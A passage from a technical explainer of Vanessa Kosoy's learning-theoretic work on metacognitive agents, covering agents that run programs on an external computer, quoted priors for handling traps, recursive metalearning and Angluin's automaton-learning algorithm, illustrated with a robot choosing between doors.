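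Chaitin's constant seems to give a positive answer. It is the probability that a universal computer halts when it runs a program made of random bits, and its binary digits pass every computable test of randomness. Anyone who knows its first n digits can work out which programs of up to n bits halt. Suppose the constant begins 0.11 in binary, so that it lies between 0.75 and 1. We run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ) to a total whenever a program of ℓ bits halts. Once the total reaches 0.75, no other program of one or two bits can halt, because it would raise the total to at least 1.

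Kosoy later noted a flaw in this answer. The procedure is certain to finish only if it receives the correct digits. If the digits are too large, the total never reaches them and the algorithm runs forever. Dropping the requirement that the algorithm always finish would make the question too easy, because Antonín Kučera and Péter Gács proved that every infinite sequence is computable from some random sequence.

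The version that matters for real agents limits the algorithm's time or memory and requires only that the extra bits look random to observers with the same limits. Kosoy leaves this version as an open problem. She suspects that a better formulation might replace the random sequence, perhaps with an infra-Bayesian set of distributions.

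## Agents that run programs on an external computer

Kosoy's metacognitive agent can act in the world and can also send a program to a computer and read the output, so it chooses which computations to learn from. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns from a fixed list of theorems. The agent learns about programs from their outputs, much as it learns about rooms and doors from its other observations.

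### A second channel

Suppose the robot has a link to a computer. Each time step then has four parts:

1. The robot acts and receives an observation and a reward from the world, as before.
2. It may also send the computer a program. The computer runs the program for a limited time and returns the output, or a notice that the program hasn't finished.
3. The robot updates a joint belief about the world and about the results of programs.
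4. It uses this belief to choose its next action and its next program.

The belief has to be joint so that the robot can learn about the world from a computation. Suppose one of two doors leads to a prize worth 30, and the robot is certain that a program P prints the name of that door. It doesn't know what P prints, so it gives each door a probability of one half. It could run P to find out where the prize is without touching either door. If P takes ten steps, and the robot could have earned 1 per step by cleaning, running P means giving up 10. It also raises the chance of choosing correctly from 0.5 to 1, which is worth 15. The difference of 5 is the *value of computation*, a quantity from older research on how to allocate thinking time. A metacognitive agent needs no separate rule for it, because choosing a program is one of its ordinary decisions.

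In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the agent's beliefs range over Γ, the set of conceivable combinations of results for all programs. Only one member of Γ is correct and the rest are mathematically impossible, but the agent can't tell which one is correct. In the Bayesian version, the agent has a distribution over Γ and an environment for each member. The infra-Bayesian version replaces these with sets of distributions. The prior can rule out crude inconsistencies, such as a program giving two different outputs. Kosoy doesn't expect a feasible agent to start with anything as strong as the ability to prove theorems about programs.

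Kosoy proposed this design in 2019, in a discussion with Abram Demski, and named it Turing reinforcement learning because it connects a reinforcement learner to a universal Turing machine. She wanted the agent to manage its own computing time. The designer of an ordinary learner decides in advance which hypotheses it has time to consider, while this agent decides as it goes along which programs are worth running. By 2023 she had changed the name to metacognitive agents, because "reinforcement learning" suggests that the agent can learn its environment, which requires an environment without traps. She now hoped to use the design to deal with traps.

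Kosoy argues against treating the computer as just another part of the environment and keeping the usual definition of regret, because one obvious way of doing this sets the standard too low and the other sets it too high. Suppose the robot faces the two doors every day, and P's output for the date names the right one. If we drop the computations from the hypothesis, it specifies only that one of the doors is right. The best the robot can guarantee is then a one-half chance of the prize, which it can get by tossing a coin without ever running P. If we instead compare the robot with one that knows every output in advance, it has to find the prize every day, even if P would take a century to run. Kosoy's standard is the reward that a policy can guarantee when it is allowed to use the computer. It requires the robot to find the prize if P is fast enough to be worth running, and not otherwise.

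### A short slow program and a long fast one

Kosoy's main example shows how computation can replace observation. A short program P1 describes part of the world but runs too slowly to give the agent the answer when it needs it. A long program P2 computes the same function quickly. The details and numbers below are only illustrative.

A panel beside the two doors has 1,000 lamps, and each morning they light up in a random pattern. The robot has one second to choose a door. The left door is right if the number of lit lamps in certain secret positions is odd, and the right door if it is even. P1 works out the secret positions by a long calculation and then names the door, which takes a minute. P2 contains the list of positions, which takes 1,000 bits to write down, and it answers almost instantly. Three hypotheses matter:

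- **H1, "P1 names the right door."** Suppose the robot considers 1,000 short programs, including P1. Each wrong one agrees with the truth about half the time, so after 20 mornings there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that any of them still fits. But knowing H1 doesn't help the robot in the one second it has.
- **H2, "P2 names the right door."** The robot could use this at once, but it would have to pick P2's list from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. Each morning reveals at most one bit about the list, so learning it from the doors takes about 1,000 mornings, or nearly three years.
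- **M, "P1 and P2 always agree."** This is a purely mathematical claim, so the robot can study it in its idle time. It runs P1 on the pattern in which only lamp 1 is lit, then on the one in which only lamp 2 is lit, and so on. If the result is "odd", that lamp is in a secret position. The 1,000 runs take less than 17 hours.

H1 and M together imply H2. The robot can therefore choose correctly after about three weeks.

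The advantage is larger if the world is noisy. Suppose the prize is behind the wrong door on 10 per cent of mornings. Learning the positions from the doors alone is now a noisy parity problem with 1,000 bits, for which no one knows a feasible algorithm. But the robot can pick out P1 from the 1,000 short programs in about 50 mornings, because P1 is right 90 per cent of the time and the others only half the time. It can then learn the positions from runs of P1 as easily as before, because those runs have no noise.

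Kosoy would like to turn this story into a theorem. For any hypothesis H about the world and any purely mathematical hypothesis M, the agent should learn to exploit the two together once it has

- enough observations of the world, relative to the complexity of H, and
- enough program runs, relative to the complexity of M.

A hypothesis is complex here if its prior probability is low. In the example, H1 has a complexity of about 10 bits and M has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the robot needs many runs but few mornings. Kosoy has proposed this guarantee as a goal but has not published a proof that any agent achieves it.

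The 1,000 runs settle M only because the robot assumes that P1 computes the parity of some set of lamps. If P1 could be any function, the robot would learn nothing from those runs about the other patterns. The robot must also find P2's list without trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. This is easy for parities without noise, but in general the agent needs a class of hypotheses about programs that it can learn efficiently.

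### Quoted priors

An agent can believe that the world is drawn from the prior that a program Z samples from, without having worked out what that prior implies. A person can similarly believe that everything in a manual is true without having read it. Kosoy describes such beliefs as being inside quotation. Z flips coins and outputs a random environment, and the agent learns about Z's prior by running Z.

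Z could sample from the Solomonoff prior by choosing a random program and using it as the environment. Since Z is short, "the world is a sample from Z" is a simple hypothesis. If the world is computable, the agent can therefore have an exact description of it, and only the agent's knowledge of computations is incomplete. The computational part remains nonrealizable because no computable hypothesis gives the result of every program.

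Quoted priors are meant to help with traps. If there are traps, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard even for a short list of small MDPs. But a simulated robot can fall down a simulated staircase without harm, so the agent can study its own prior by trial and error. Kosoy has sketched a simplified version:

1. Start with a prior for which the agent can quickly compute the probability of each possible next observation after any history. A prior over a small set of MDPs qualifies.
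2. Use simulations to look for a simple pattern in these probabilities. A pattern is a coarse infra-Bayesian model with few states, which might also specify some actions that are safe to take.
3. Plan for the coarse model, which is much easier than planning for the full prior.
4. As real observations come in, repeat the search for futures that start from the present history.

In the earlier corridor example, every room has two doors and the robot must reach a dock before the staircase. Suppose there are 100 rooms and 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about which doors lead to the dock. Unknown to the robot, at least one left door leads to the dock under every hypothesis. The robot repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random and simulates a walk in which it always turns left. After 1,000 successful walks, it can enter the real corridor confident that this rule works at least 99 per cent of the time,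 because a worse rule would succeed 1,000 times in a row with a probability below 0.00005. It could also have checked all 1,000 hypotheses one by one, but sampling works even for priors too large to list.

Many corridors have no such rule, or none that the robot can find in reasonable time, so the problem remains NP-hard. The robot can then rely only on the guarantee from a coarse model. If every hypothesis has three doors to the dock, all in different rooms, the robot reaches the dock with probability 7/8 by choosing doors at random. Kosoy calls guarantees of this kind opportunistic, because the agent benefits from a useful pattern whenever one exists from its current position onwards.

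The agent cannot use simulation to find out which of its hypotheses is true. A robot that assigns probability 0.6 to a room behind the door and 0.4 to a staircase can calculate that going through is the better bet, but it may still fall down the stairs. The proposal therefore makes a good gamble easier to compute, but keeping regret low under both hypotheses remains impossible.

Several steps have no proof. Kosoy thinks an efficient algorithm for learning the coarse models probably exists under suitable assumptions, but she doesn't give one. There is also no proven bound on how much reward the agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. The first step also excludes the richest priors. Drawing a world from the Solomonoff prior is simple in principle, but the agent needs worlds that match what it has already seen. If the prior gave the agent's history a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the agent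 would have to draw about a trillion worlds to find one match. In her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that metacognitive agents seemed increasingly important but that an in-depth analysis was still pending.

### Learning how to learn

An agent can also have quoted beliefs about computations. For example, it might believe that the probabilities printed by a program Q are correct. This can become circular, because Q's output is itself the result of a computation. Suppose Q prints 0.9 as the probability of a claim if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the agent can't run Q. To trust Q, the agent's own probability p for the claim has to satisfy

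$$p=0.9\,p+0.3\,(1-p)$$

which gives p = 0.75. Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one consistent belief of this kind always exists.

She uses such beliefs to define a form of self-improvement, which she presented in a 2023 talk. Each hypothesis about computations comes with a prior over more detailed versions of itself. An agent is *recursively metalearning* if its regret bound is good enough and its hypothesis class also contains, for every hypothesis, the claim that the hypothesis and its prior are both right. This claim may be only slightly more complex than the original hypothesis. Such an agent can use one fact it learns about computations to learn others faster.

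Suppose the building has many panels, each with its own slow program, and the robot learns that these programs never depend on more than ten lamps. For the next panel, it can light random halves of the lamps until the program returns "odd", then keep halving that set until one secret lamp remains. It can repeat this to find the other secret lamps. About 130 runs are enough, compared with 1,000 for the first panel.

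### Angluin's algorithm

The robot found the secret positions easily because it could choose P1's inputs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests building on a similar result for finite automata. In 1987 Dana Angluin published an algorithm that learns any finite automaton from two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner gives the automaton a string and sees its answer. In a counterexample query, the learner proposes an automaton and, if the proposal is wrong, receives a string on which the proposed and true automata differ.

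For example, suppose the unknown automaton answers "yes" if the number of ones in a string is a multiple of three. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It tries the empty string (yes), 0 (yes) and 1 (no). Different answers must come from different states, so there are at least two states, one reached by the empty string and one by 1.
2. It tries 10 and 11 to see where the second state leads. Both answers are "no", so it assumes that the automaton stays in that state. Its first proposal is an automaton that says "yes" only to strings without any ones.
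3. It asks for a counterexample and receives 111, for which the true answer is "yes".
4. It compares the beginnings of 111. Both 1 and 11 get a "no", but adding another 1 gives "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second. The two strings must therefore lead to different states. From now on, the learner tests each string both as it is and with a 1 added.

| String | Answer | Answer with a 1 added |
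|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | No |
| 11 | No | Yes |
| 111 | Yes | No |

The string 111 behaves like the empty string, so the learner now has three states. It uses the same two tests to find which state each one leads to after a 0 or a 1, and its second proposal is correct. It has tried 14 strings in total.

Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals for an automaton with n states. The number of membership queries is polynomial in n and in the length of the longest counterexample. The learner needs both kinds of query. For example, an automaton that accepts only one 40-bit password has 42 states, but a learner that can only test strings might have to try about a trillion. If the learner can also propose an automaton that rejects every string, it receives the password as the counterexample.

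### Running programs in place of queries

A metacognitive agent makes a membership query by running a program. Nobody gives the agent counterexamples, but Kosoy describes situations in which it can obtain them.

If the agent only cares about inputs from a known distribution, it can test its proposal on inputs drawn at random from it. A proposal that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of such inputs has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 460 tests. This method would almost certainly not find the 40-bit password, but an agent that meets only random inputs would very rarely need it.

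If the agent has to predict the outputs of a series of programs, it can answer with its current proposal. Each mistake is then a counterexample, so the number of mistakes is at most polynomial in the size of the automaton.

Kosoy hopes that planning can also supply counterexamples, whenever a policy based on a coarse model does worse in simulation than the model predicted. In the corridor, suppose the model predicts that always turning left succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but only 950 of 1,000 simulated walks reach the dock. The gap of about 0.04 builds up over at most 100 rooms, so in some room the model's prediction must be wrong by at least 0.0004 on average. The agent can find that room by comparing the model's probabilities with the prior's along the simulated walks, because the exact probabilities are quick to compute in this example. Kosoy assumes that the agent can find a counterexample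 in general, but doesn't say how.

Her suggestion for priors that the agent can't sample efficiently is more speculative. The agent could treat its growing budget of computing time as a sequence, and use what it has found so far to learn to predict what it would find with more time.

The number of queries Angluin's algorithm needs grows with the number of states, which can be exponential in the length of the machine's description. For example, the string machine of forty boxes that checks for a repeating pattern corresponds to an automaton with at least a trillion states. Kosoy would like the number of queries to grow with the length of the description instead. With unlimited computing time, the halving algorithm comes close to this, because it needs at most L counterexamples to learn a machine whose description is L bits long.

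Running time is the harder problem. A chain of boxes can compute any small logic circuit if each box computes one gate and adds the result to the string, so short chains can compute pseudorandom functions. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time learner can predict these functions on new inputs, even if it can choose the inputs it learns from. No algorithm would then be able to learn all short string machines efficiently, and an efficient agent would have to leave some out or treat their outputs as random.

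### Side effects and inexhaustible mathematics

The treatment of traps assumes that running a program is safe even when acting in the world is not, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes this only for most programs. Kosoy mentions code that exploits a hardware flaw as a possible exception. She suggests that the agent could partly randomize the exact code it runs. Suppose that for any program, one in a million equivalent versions triggers the flaw. An agent that selects versions by a fixed rule might select harmful ones repeatedly. If it picks versions at random, the chance of triggering the flaw while running 1,000 programs is at most 0.1 per cent. Kosoy compares this with quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random among its better options instead of taking the best. Randomization wouldn't help with a program that overheats the computer in every version.

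The agent also has to survive while it computes. A robot that runs simulations for a week before looking for its charger may run out of power.

An agent never finishes learning about computations, and Kosoy suspects that what remains always includes new structure as well as separate facts. The difference is hard to define, because one fact can determine the output of infinitely many programs. For instance, an agent that learns that 2 + 2 = 4 knows the output of every program that prints 0 if 2 + 2 = 4 and does something else otherwise. She conjectures that every true hypothesis about computations, within a class such as tree automata, has a more detailed true version that the agent could not get just by adding a finite number of observed results. She thinks this is very probable but has not proved it.

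In the 2019 discussion, Demski suggested that an agent could test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then apply them to harder programs it can't run. Kosoy agreed that the idea had merit but saw no need to study it with formal logic. The robot did something similar when it ran P1 on 1,000 patterns of lamps and predicted P1's answers for the rest.

How much an agent can gain from running programs on an external computer depends on its hypothesis class for computations, and nobody has found a suitable one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests tree automata and, more generally, string machines. A tree automaton can determine whether the value of an arithmetic expression is odd, but not whether it is prime, because its finitely many states can only track properties like remainders. String machines can express far more, but their full class is too large to learn efficiently. Kosoy proposes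 restricting them, for example by limiting how many levels of machines may write and run other machines, and studying how the resources needed for learning depend on such limits.
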